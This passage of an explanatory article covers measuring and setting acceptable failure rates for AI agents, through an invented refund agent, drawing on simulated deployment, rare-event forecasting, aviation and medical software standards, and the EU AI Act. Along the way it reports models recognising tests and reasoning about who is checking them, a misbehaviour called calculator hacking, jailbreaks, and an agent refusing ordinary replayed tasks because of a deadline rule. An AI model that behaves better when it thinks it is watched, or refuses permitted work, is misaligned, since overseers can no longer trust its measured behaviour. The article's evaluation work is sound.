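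Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that simple assumption across all 20 categories and found no overall gain. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20, but its average score was slightly worse. Without calculator hacking, the two averages would have been nearly equal. The old rate is a good guess when little has changed, and in many categories GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2. In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better estimate in 8. A shop should therefore look at both estimates and, if they differ widely, read the simulated replies before relying on either.

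To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since corrected this.

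Changes in what users ask about caused smaller errors, but the rates still drifted while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more during one model's use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best sample, but these can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

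The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release if OpenAI had run it then. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new. The researchers take this as evidence that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the search never misses anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is thin because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

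#### Agents that use tools

The shop's agent looks up orders and pays refunds, so it is harder to simulate than a chatbot. If a new agent replayed old conversations with live tools, it could refund customers a second time. Williams and colleagues instead have another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded coding tasks from OpenAI staff, then showed a model a real and a simulated recording and asked it which was real.

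At first the simulated version fooled this model only 11.6% of the time. The model that played the tools then received the original recording, the program files from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. The researchers had adjusted both models' instructions over eight rounds to reach this result, and another judge might still spot the difference. The shop has an easier task, because it can restore a copy of its order database from the day of each conversation.

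OpenAI points out that companies can't normally share private conversations, so outside evaluators usually have no such records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The method still identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

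### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will fail less often in testing than with customers, and the volume formula will underestimate how many failures users meet.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the type of test. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file with a name typical of coding tests. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

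A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about who might be checking its work. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62% to 76% of tests designed to detect scheming or cheating. Explicit statements that the model was in a safety test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 27% of those tests. The models used to read the reasoning also classified such thoughts as influencing the model's actions more often in the tests than in real conversations. The experiment didn't measure how much this changed the failure rates.

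Figures from simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all these measures. These conversations lack most of the clues that reveal a test, because real people wrote the messages. Tools can still reveal one. One participant in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models start to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. In the shop's test copy, a customer called "Test User" or a payment system that always fails could have the same effect. Evaluators can check for this by showing the agent's model a mix of test and real transcripts and asking it to sort them. If it can tell them apart, they should find out which clues it used before they rely on the failure rate.

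### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Deployment simulation can measure only failures that occur often enough to be counted. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Anthropic describes a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak that fails thousands of times during testing may still work once in a million attempts after release.

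Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from inputs that haven't failed yet. An input with a 1% chance of failure and one with a one-in-a-billion chance will both usually pass a single run. But the first is much closer to failing, and a set of inputs like it gives some idea of how likely the worst input in a much larger set is to fail.

They begin with a test set of 100 to 1,000 inputs and estimate the per-prompt failure probability of each. Only the ten largest matter for the forecast. They convert each of these probabilities, p, into a score,

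ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Next they note what share of the test inputs has a score at least that high. In a set of 1,000 inputs, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest. When they plot the logarithm of the share against the score, the ten points lie roughly on a straight line, so they fit

ln(share) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Finally they extend the line. Among n inputs in real use, the worst should have roughly the score that one input in n reaches. Setting the share to 1/n gives

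ψ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose the shop did this with 1,000 conversations, and the fitted line put the failure rate of the tenth-worst conversation at 0.1% and that of the worst at 1%. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of conversations multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 conversations would then fail about 4.6% of the time. The shop handles 200,000 a day, so it should expect tomorrow's worst conversation to fail about 16% of the time, even though the worst one it tested fails only about 1% of the time.

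The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in language models, but they rely mainly on its fit to their data.

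#### How accurate the forecasts were

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the failure probability of the worst request among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models, test sizes and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close.

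The average error across all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by factors of many thousands. Fitting a standard curve to all the probabilities, instead of a line to the ten largest, gave an average error factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is.

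The shop can use forecasts like these to judge whether a rare failure is likely to become a daily event, but not whether it will happen three times a day or thirty. Because the line is based on only ten points from the test, one unusual input can tilt it.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from its token probabilities. A forbidden refund can happen in many different ways, so the shop would have to run each conversation many times, and running 1,000 conversations 100 times each takes 100,000 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on inputs that clearly won't make the top ten. In a smaller experiment that used repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the worst input would fail in more than half of its runs and were right 75% of the time.

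The method assumes that inputs in real use come from the same source as those in the test, just more of them. This held in the experiments because the researchers created both sets with the same instructions. It wouldn't hold for a shop that starts selling a new type of product, or one whose customers change their requests after seeing what works. The researchers also never forecast for more than about a thousand times the number of inputs in the test. They expect the line to continue further, but checking this would take millions or billions of inputs.

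### Measuring very low rates with fewer runs

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, so "five nines" means success in 99.999% of runs, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring a failure rate that low by ordinary sampling takes about ten million runs if the standard error is to be a tenth of the rate, because evaluators need to see about 100 failures.

If failures cluster, evaluators can use fewer runs by testing risky inputs more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is called importance sampling. For example, one version of the shop's agent fails half the time on 0.6% of conversations. If evaluators already know that these are gift returns, they can draw 2,000 of their 4,000 test conversations from gift returns, and about 1,000 of those will fail. Gift returns are about 83 times as common in this test as in real traffic, so each failure counts as 1/83 of a failure.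 The weighted total is about 12 failures in 4,000 conversations, or 0.3%, the same as before. But this estimate is based on about 1,000 failures instead of 12, which reduces the margin of error for gift returns to about 4% of their failure rate.

In general, if P(z) is how often input z occurs in real use and Q(z) is how often it occurs in the test, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over all failed runs,

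where N is the total number of runs. The formula also shows the risk. The other 2,000 test conversations have to represent the remaining 99.4% of traffic, so each failure among them counts as about two. If evaluators are wrong about where the failures are, the estimate becomes less precise than that of an ordinary test.

Testers usually don't know in advance where the failures are. Kim and colleagues use a program to find them with the cross-entropy method. The program starts by choosing the names and numbers in a maths problem at random, with every value equally likely, and runs the model on the resulting versions. It then makes the values from the versions the model failed somewhat more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it mostly picks versions the model tends to fail. For the final estimate, the researchers choose 10% to 50% of the versions in the original way, so that a failure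 on a version the program rarely picks can't have an enormous weight.

In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. That result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote on the same problem, the method needed almost as many runs as ordinary sampling. In the 52 combinations of model, problem and number of votes where the researchers mixed in 10%, the median reduction in runs was just under threefold, and only six combinations had a reduction of more than tenfold. The reductions were largest where failures were rare and concentrated on few inputs.

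The estimates revealed differences between models that would look equally good on ordinary tests. On one problem, both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed more than twice as often (0.061% versus 0.025%). Both failure rates are still well above one in 100,000. When a model never failed, the researchers could say only that its failure rate was probably below about 0.0005%.

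To use this method, the shop would need to describe refund requests as a set of variables, such as the product, the days since purchase, the price, the reason for the return and how often the customer has already asked. It would also need to know how common each combination is among its customers, because all versions of the maths problems were treated as equally likely, whereas some refund requests are more common than others. The shop should expect savings nearer the low end, because each customer gets one answer rather than a majority vote, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting. The values the method favours may be more useful to the shop than the saved runs, because they show developers which requests to look at first.

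Other researchers apply the same idea to a model's replies instead of its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampfrom an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies much more often, and weighting each reply by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the unsafe one. If the original would write a certain reply once in a million runs and the unsafe version once in ten, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues use only the original model. They pause it partway through its replies and spend more of the remaining runs on the replies that seem to be heading towards a failure, judging by the model's internal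 activity. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't see that activity or calculate how likely the model is to produce a given reply, so it will have to vary the conversations instead.

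## How low must the rate be?

At a failure rate of 0.3%, the shop's agent pays about 600 forbidden refunds a day. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm the shop and its customers can bear, so the people responsible have to base the acceptance criterion on that limit.

### From a harm to a limit

For the refund agent, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Name the harm. When the agent pays a forbidden refund, the shop loses money that it will rarely get back.
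2. Rate the severity, assuming the worst that could plausibly follow from one failure. Here that is a modest loss, and nobody gets hurt.
3. State the exposure. The agent handles 200,000 conversations a day.
4. Set the number of harmful events the shop will tolerate. Its managers settle on two forbidden refunds a day.
5. Divide the tolerable number by the exposure. Two in 200,000 is 1 in 100,000 conversations.

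The measured rate is 300 times this limit. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.16%, is 160 times the limit, so the current agent would still exceed it in a larger test.

The hard part is choosing the limit of two forbidden refunds a day, and it helps to estimate what that limit would cost. If the average forbidden refund were $40, two a day would cost about $29,000 a year and 600 a day about $8.8 million. Managers can compare the $29,000 with what the shop already loses to mistakes and fraud, and with the cost of preventing more failures. No number of test conversations can prove that the agent meets a limit of zero, and the only sure way to meet it is to let the agent pay no refunds at all.

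The limit is valid only for the exposure used to calculate it. If traffic doubles, the rate has to fall to 1 in 200,000 to keep the count at two a day. The limit also depends on the unit. If one conversation in ten contains a refund request, 1 in 100,000 conversations is the same as 1 in 10,000 refund requests. The shop should therefore write down the daily count and the exposure next to the rate.

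Aircraft regulators reached their best-known number in the same way. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, which left one per ten million hours for all systems together. Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous failure proved impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of that rate. The result was one per billion flight hours for each failure, usually written 10⁻⁹.

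All three inputs were rough. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed to meet it and the engineering rules that go with it have proved acceptably safe in service. A shop can also start from rough inputs if it records them and checks them against experience. If its agent can lose money in several ways, the shop has to divide its total tolerance among them, as the British regulators did.

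### A separate limit for each severity

The FAA sorts failures into five classes by their effects and allows each class a different probability, averaged over all the hours that aircraft of the type will fly.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
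| Major | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step up in severity from minor. The FAA also defines "about". A calculated probability may be up to twice the limit for major failures and up to three times the limit for the two more severe classes. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures.

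The shop can draw up a similar list. Only the refund row below comes from the earlier calculation. The other tolerable numbers are also invented.

| Failure | Harm | Tolerable number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a refund the customer is owed | The customer has to complain to get the money | 20 a day | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| The agent pays a forbidden refund | The shop loses money | 2 a day | 1 in 100,000 conversations |
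| The agent reveals another customer's home address | Someone may be in danger, and nobody can undo the disclosure | 1 a year | 1 in 73 million conversations |

Suppose the shop instead set a single limit of 1 in 100,000 for all three failures together. An agent that made no mistakes about refunds could meet it while revealing two home addresses a day. An agent that revealed an address once in a million conversations would be at a tenth of the limit but would still reveal 73 customers' addresses a year.

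If developers limit only the total number of failures, weighted by severity, they could still offset a rise in disclosed addresses by preventing enough forbidden refunds. That would not help the people whose addresses the agent disclosed. A separate limit on each type of failure prevents this. A weighted total can still be useful for comparing two agents that both meet every limit.

Severity can also vary within one kind of failure. Two forbidden refunds a day cost $3,650 a year if each is $5, and $3.65 million if each is $5,000. The shop can keep two a day as the overall limit and add a stricter limit for large refunds. If it tolerates one forbidden refund a month above $500, for example, that limit is 1 in 6 million conversations.

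Ordinary testing can't verify limits this strict. At a rate of 1 in 73 million, evaluators would have to run a full year's conversations to expect a single failure. Aircraft regulators face the same difficulty, and for catastrophic failures they don't rely on probability alone. Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The equivalent rule for the shop would be that a single mistake by the model must never be enough to reveal an address. Developers would then have to add a safeguard outside the model to stop such a mistake from causing harm.

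### How safety standards treat software

Industries that have long used software in dangerous places disagree about whether to put a number on its failures at all.

#### Numerical targets

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as an emergency shutdown. It gives each safety function one of four safety integrity levels. A poster by PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the limits for each level. If a function rarely has to act, its probability of failing each time it is needed must be below 1 in 10 at level 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at level 4. If it is in frequent or continuous use, its rate of dangerous failures must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour at level 1 and below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level 4.

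Engineers choose the level based on the risk. The part of the standard that covers this choice, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers both numerical and qualitative methods, to be selected according to the industry and the circumstances.

The refund agent works around the clock, so the hourly limits apply. Level 1, the lowest, allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The shop's criterion of two forbidden refunds a day is more than 8,000 times that limit. This is reasonable for an error that costs money but would be alarming if the agent controlled a machine. Developers should consider what kind of harm the standard was written for before borrowing a level from it.

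Even here, the numbers apply mainly to hardware. Parts wear out and break at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail. But a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The standard therefore prescribes measures that software developers must take to reach each level, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, explains.

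A language model resembles both a mechanical part and conventional software. Its outputs vary at random, so evaluators can measure a failure rate as they would for a mechanical part. But its failures also cluster on particular requests, as programming mistakes do, and every copy of the model shares them. A numerical target suits the refund agent better than it suits conventional software, as long as the shop doesn't treat the failures as independent.

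#### Prescribed development work

Aviation sets numerical limits on failure rates for aircraft systems but not for the software inside them. According to the FAA, engineers once found design errors by testing a system exhaustively. Complex systems have too many possible states for that, so manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and construction. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more rigorous the work has to be.

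For software, the FAA accepts a standard called DO-178, currently in edition DO-178C. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more checks on the developers' work and more independence for the people doing the checking. Developers don't have to show that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

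For the refund agent, this approach would mean writing a requirement for every rule in the refund policy, gathering evidence that the requirements are complete and correct, and linking tests to each one. That would be worthwhile, because no model can apply the policy reliably if it contradicts itself on opened goods. The approach would also work well for the program that sends the payment.

Good development work can't do as much for the model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. No reviewer can identify which of them implement the rule on opened goods. A team could complete all the prescribed work and still have an agent that pays forbidden refunds in 0.3% of conversations, so good development work can't replace a measured rate for this kind of software.

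#### Assuming that the software will fail

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has an often misquoted rule about the probability of failure. Under the 2006 edition, if software could cause a hazard by departing from its specification, "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%", as quoted by the Johner Institute. Read literally, this would make almost any risk from stand-alone software unacceptable. The version amended in 2015 still includes "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", but only for determining the software's safety class. Georg Heidenreich, a member of a German standards committee who followed the drafting, says the assumption was never meant for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

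IEC's amendment *Medical device software* (2015) defines three classes by the harm that remains possible after protections outside the software have taken effect.

- Class A software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Class B software leaves an unacceptable risk of an injury that isn't serious.
- Class C software leaves an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

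The class determines what work is required. For example, all software needs system tests with pass-or-fail criteria, but only class C software needs a detailed design for every unit. Manufacturers can lower the class by adding protection outside the software. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, notes that only hardware protection counted before 2015. Since then, an independent program or a hospital procedure can count too.

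The amended first edition of IEC 62304 still applies while the second is in preparation. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected the final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029.

Once the class is settled, manufacturers can use realistic probabilities to estimate the risk. They follow ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which separates the probability that a hazardous situation arises from the probability that it then leads to harm. To find the highest acceptable probability of a software failure, the Johner Institute recommends starting with the highest acceptable probability of the harm and dividing it by the probability of each step that has to follow the failure.

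Suppose a program can display the wrong medicine, and its makers will accept one death in ten million uses. If staff overlook one wrong display in ten, and one overlooked mistake in a hundred is fatal, the program may display the wrong medicine once in 10,000 uses:

0.0000001 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0001.

This is the same division as for the shop, but it also accounts for what happens after the failure. The result is only as accurate as the estimates of the later steps. If staff overlook half of the mistakes instead of a tenth, the program's failure rate has to be five times lower.

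The refund agent can't injure anyone, so it would be in class A. The assumption behind the classes is still useful to the shop. Its developers can assume that the agent will pay any refund a customer asks for and reveal anything it can read, then work out what would happen. If the agent can pay up to $5,000 without a check, one bad refund could cost the shop $5,000. If a separate program rejects payments above $50, it could cost at most $50. And if the agent can read only the record of the customer it is talking to, it has no other customer's address to reveal. That restriction is far more convincing evidence of meeting the limit of 1 in 73 million than any test result.

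The shop needs something from each of these traditions. Numerical limits suit failures frequent enough to count, and development work suits the refund policy and the payment program. For failures too severe or too rare to measure, it is safest to assume the model will make the mistake.

### What EU law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, before putting them on the market or into service. Under paragraph 8, they must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

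"Prior defined" means that a provider must choose the threshold before running the test, so it can't pick one to fit the results. "Probabilistic" means that the law accepts a rate of failure as a standard rather than demanding perfection. The article contains no numbers, so a provider still has to derive its own. Paragraph 5 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard separately as well as for the system as a whole, so a single average isn't enough.

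These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, set both dates. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that decided whether customers could buy on credit might.

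### Three shortcuts

#### Copying a round number

A 95% threshold would be too low for the refund agent. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant that had to pass at least 95% of its safety tests to be released, and calls this "near-zero tolerance". If the refund agent were safe in 95% of conversations, it would fail in 10,000 a day, 5,000 times what the shop will accept. Even 99%, the minimum Maiorano suggests for healthcare, would allow 2,000 failures a day.

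The comparison is a little unfair, because Maiorano's safety tests include deliberate attacks and other difficult requests. A system that fails 5% of those may fail far less often in ordinary use. This is also why a percentage can't simply be copied from one product to another. The acceptable percentage depends on how difficult the tests are, how often customers make similar requests and how much harm a failure does, all of which differ between products.

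The Johner Institute's own rule of thumb has the same limitation. Under this rule, well-tested new software can be assumed to fail in at most 1% of uses. The refund agent's failure rate of 0.3% is lower than that but still 300 times the agent's limit.

#### Taking what the current model achieves

Maiorano's team based some of its other thresholds on the system's existing performance. Before the study, the system completed about 92% to 95% of its tasks, so the team set the minimum at 80% to leave a margin. The system could therefore fail two and a half to four times as often as before and still pass. If the shop allowed the same margin, it would approve an agent that paid 1,500 to 2,400 forbidden refunds a day.

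A threshold based on past results can show that something has broken. In Maiorano's study, the first two versions cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, and the tests blocked both. But such a threshold can't show that the old performance was acceptable, since the shop's current agent would pass any test that compared it only with itself.

The British regulators also began with an accident rate, one severe accident per million flight hours, and used it to work out how much risk Concorde's systems could be allowed to add. The rate didn't come from Concorde's own record, since they were still deciding whether to certify it. The shop could likewise start from its total losses to refund errors before it had an agent, if its managers thought those losses tolerable.

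#### Matching human performance

Matching human staff may not be enough, although that standard seems fairer because the shop already accepts their mistakes. Suppose staff pay a forbidden refund in 1 conversation in 1,000. An agent with the same rate would pay 200 forbidden refunds a day, a hundred times more than the managers will accept. The managers may have tolerated that rate in staff only because they didn't know about it, or because a few staff handled too few conversations for it to matter.

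The human rate is also hard to measure. Evaluators would need to give staff the same conversations as the agent, with the same definition of failure and the same reviewers. If staff made 4 mistakes in 4,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 0.26%, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent matches staff. In aviation, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of flight crew errors, and instead asks manufacturers to show that crews can recognise a problem and have time to act.

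Staff and an agent with the same failure rate can also pose different risks. An employee who misreads the policy makes mistakes until a colleague notices, but the other staff are unaffected. If customers find wording that persuades the agent, it works in every conversation. Staff may also be most careful with large refunds, while an agent may be just as likely to wrongly approve a refund of $5,000 as one of $5.

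A human baseline shows only whether customers and the shop would be better off with the agent than with the staff it replaces. This comparison can justify rejecting an agent that meets its limits but does worse than people, or reconsidering a limit so strict that the shop keeps a more error-prone human process. The shop should compare the agent and staff separately at each severity level, because fewer small errors can't make up for more disclosed addresses.

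### Who may accept what remains

An agent that meets its criterion will still pay up to two forbidden refunds a day, and someone has to accept those losses. For the definition of acceptable risk, IEC 62304 refers manufacturers to the section of ISO 14971 on management responsibilities. In aviation, manufacturers propose how to show that a design is safe, and the FAA decides whether they have succeeded. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, but it doesn't specify who makes that judgement.

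Who decides what failure rate is acceptable should depend on who bears the harm. Forbidden refunds cost the shop money, so its head of finance can accept them in return for faster service. The head of finance should not accept the disclosure of home addresses to save money, because the harm would fall on customers, who haven't agreed to it. That decision belongs to a senior executive responsible for customers' data, and the law limits what even that executive may accept.

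Developers and evaluators should inform the decision but not make it. Developers know what it would take to lower the rate, and evaluators know how uncertain the measured rate is. But developers usually have a deadline to meet, and evaluators don't pay for the refunds. The person who accepts the risk needs the authority to stop the release, and should sign a short record that names the failure, the limit, the exposure it is based on and the reasons for choosing it.

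The head of finance should sign the limit before the test, because a big improvement can tempt people to relax it. If the next version of the agent fails in 0.02% of conversations, a fifteenth of the current rate, the team will want to release it, but it would still pay 40 forbidden refunds a day. The head of finance may decide that 40 is tolerable, but then has to sign a new record that gives the reasons and the expected cost.

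## How does a rate become a fault that developers can fix?

To cut forbidden refunds from 600 a day to two, the shop must trace its failure rate to specific faults that developers can repair, such as a wrong document, a missing check or a confusing instruction. Someone must read the failed conversations, group them by what triggers the failure, locate the faulty part of the system and test the diagnosis with an experiment.

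### Reading and grouping the failures

A conventional program often stops where it fails and reports an error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and keep going. A forbidden refund looks the same as a permitted one in the shop's accounts. A reviewer therefore starts at the payment and reads backwards to find the earliest step that made the refund likely.

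This takes much more work when transcripts are long. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent may take hundreds of steps, only one of which introduces the error, and language models can be unreliable at finding that step in long transcripts. The shop has only 12 short conversations, so one person can read them all in an afternoon. With 1,200 failures, reviewers could read a random hundred, decide on the groups, and then have a model sort the rest while they check samples of its work.

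In 8 of the 12 conversations, the agent follows an outdated policy page. The customer wants to return something bought 31 to 60 days ago. The agent searches the shop's help pages, finds the old page, which allows returns for 60 days, and issues a refund, although the current policy allows only 30. In the other 4, the agent refunds more than its limit or refunds the wrong order.

These groups are based on the trigger, the condition that sets the failure off, because developers need to group failures that a single change could fix. Grouping by harm would have put all 12 together, since each one cost the shop money, and grouping by product would have split the eight across shoes, kettles and headphones.

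The reviewer also has to look at conversations that went well, because something present in every failure may be just as common in the successes. Suppose the agent retrieved the old page in 40 of the 4,000 conversations. Then 8 of those 40 (20%) ended in a forbidden refund, compared with 4 of the other 3,960 (0.1%), which is strong evidence that the page contributes to the failures. If the agent had instead retrieved the page in 2,700 conversations, it would appear in about 8 of the 12 failures by chance alone.

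OpenAI made the same comparison to explain why its models had started mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators then knew to examine how that personality was trained.

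### Finding the part responsible

A trigger shows when the agent fails, but developers also need to know which part of the system to change. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how a team sorted the errors of a tool for finding leaked passwords and keys by likely source: the model, prompt, input, surrounding software, dataset or label. Each source called for a different fix. For example, the team looked at how the prompt and input presented the text when the model assessed the wrong piece of it, and corrected the data when a label was wrong.

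The list needs a few more entries for an agent that can pay refunds. Here, "the prompt" means the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

| Where the fault may be | What a reviewer would find | One change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent had the right rule and the right order details but still paid | Run the conversation on another model |
| Prompt | The instructions omit this case or contradict each other | Add or remove one instruction |
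| Retrieved documents | The agent correctly followed a page that is wrong | Remove or correct the page |
| Tool | The order lookup returned the wrong purchase date | Enter the right date by hand |
| Permissions | The agent made a payment it should never have been able to make | Lower its payment limit |
| Interface | The customer selected one order on screen, but the agent never received the selection | Pass the order number to the agent |
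| The test itself | The refund was allowed, or the test copy held old data | Correct the data or the verdict and count again |

Faults that people blame on the model can come from the product around it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

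The test can also be at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that certain tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Correcting the test and switching to less restrictive software around the model raised the score to 95% without any retraining.

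A failure can have more than one cause. The eight late refunds happened because a page was outdated, the search retrieved it, and the payment program never checked the purchase date. Changing any one of these would have prevented the refunds. The reviewer should record all three causes, because changing the easiest one may not prevent the most failures in future.

### Testing the diagnosis

The outdated page is so far only a suspected cause. *DoVer* (2025) treats a suspected cause as a hypothesis to test. Developers change one message, plan or tool call at the point where they think the agent went wrong, then run the agent again. GitHub's team likewise changed one major thing at a time. If the shop removed the page and switched to a newer model on the same day, it could not tell which change had helped.

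The shop's developers can run each of the eight conversations 50 times with the page and 50 times without it, keeping everything else the same. That takes 800 runs. If forbidden refunds are common with the page and almost disappear without it, the diagnosis is right.

To tell whether a fix works, developers need to replay the failure both with and without it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five old mistakes by AI agents that maintained a collection of personal documents, each three times with the fix and three times without. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the mistake never occurred, with or without the fix. A developer who had replayed only the fixed version would have credited the fix in all three. The model may have improved since the original mistakes, or the replay may have lacked something that had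 triggered them. Three runs are also too few to rule out a mistake that still happens occasionally.

A replay has to reproduce the original circumstances, including the date. Aliabadi's agents worked on old copies of the files but could read the computer's current clock, so old deadlines looked urgent. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs, following a rule about approaching deadlines. The shop's developers could easily make the same mistake by replaying October's conversations in December with the real date. Every purchase would then be more than 60 days old, so the agent would refuse the refunds even with the old page, and the fault would seem to have disappeared.

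### Why the fix needs fresh conversations

Removing the page should eliminate 8 of the 12 failures, leaving 4 in 4,000, or about 0.1%. The developers have to confirm this forecast on conversations they did not use in the diagnosis.

The 12 bad conversations would make almost any fix look good, because the evaluators selected them for having failed once, and many may pass a second run with no change to the agent. Using all 4,000 old conversations removes this bias but leaves another, because the developers chose to fix the biggest group of failures in that sample, and chance may have helped make it the biggest. If they then patched the other four failures one by one, the failure rate on the old sample would be zero, but triggers that did not occur in it would remain.

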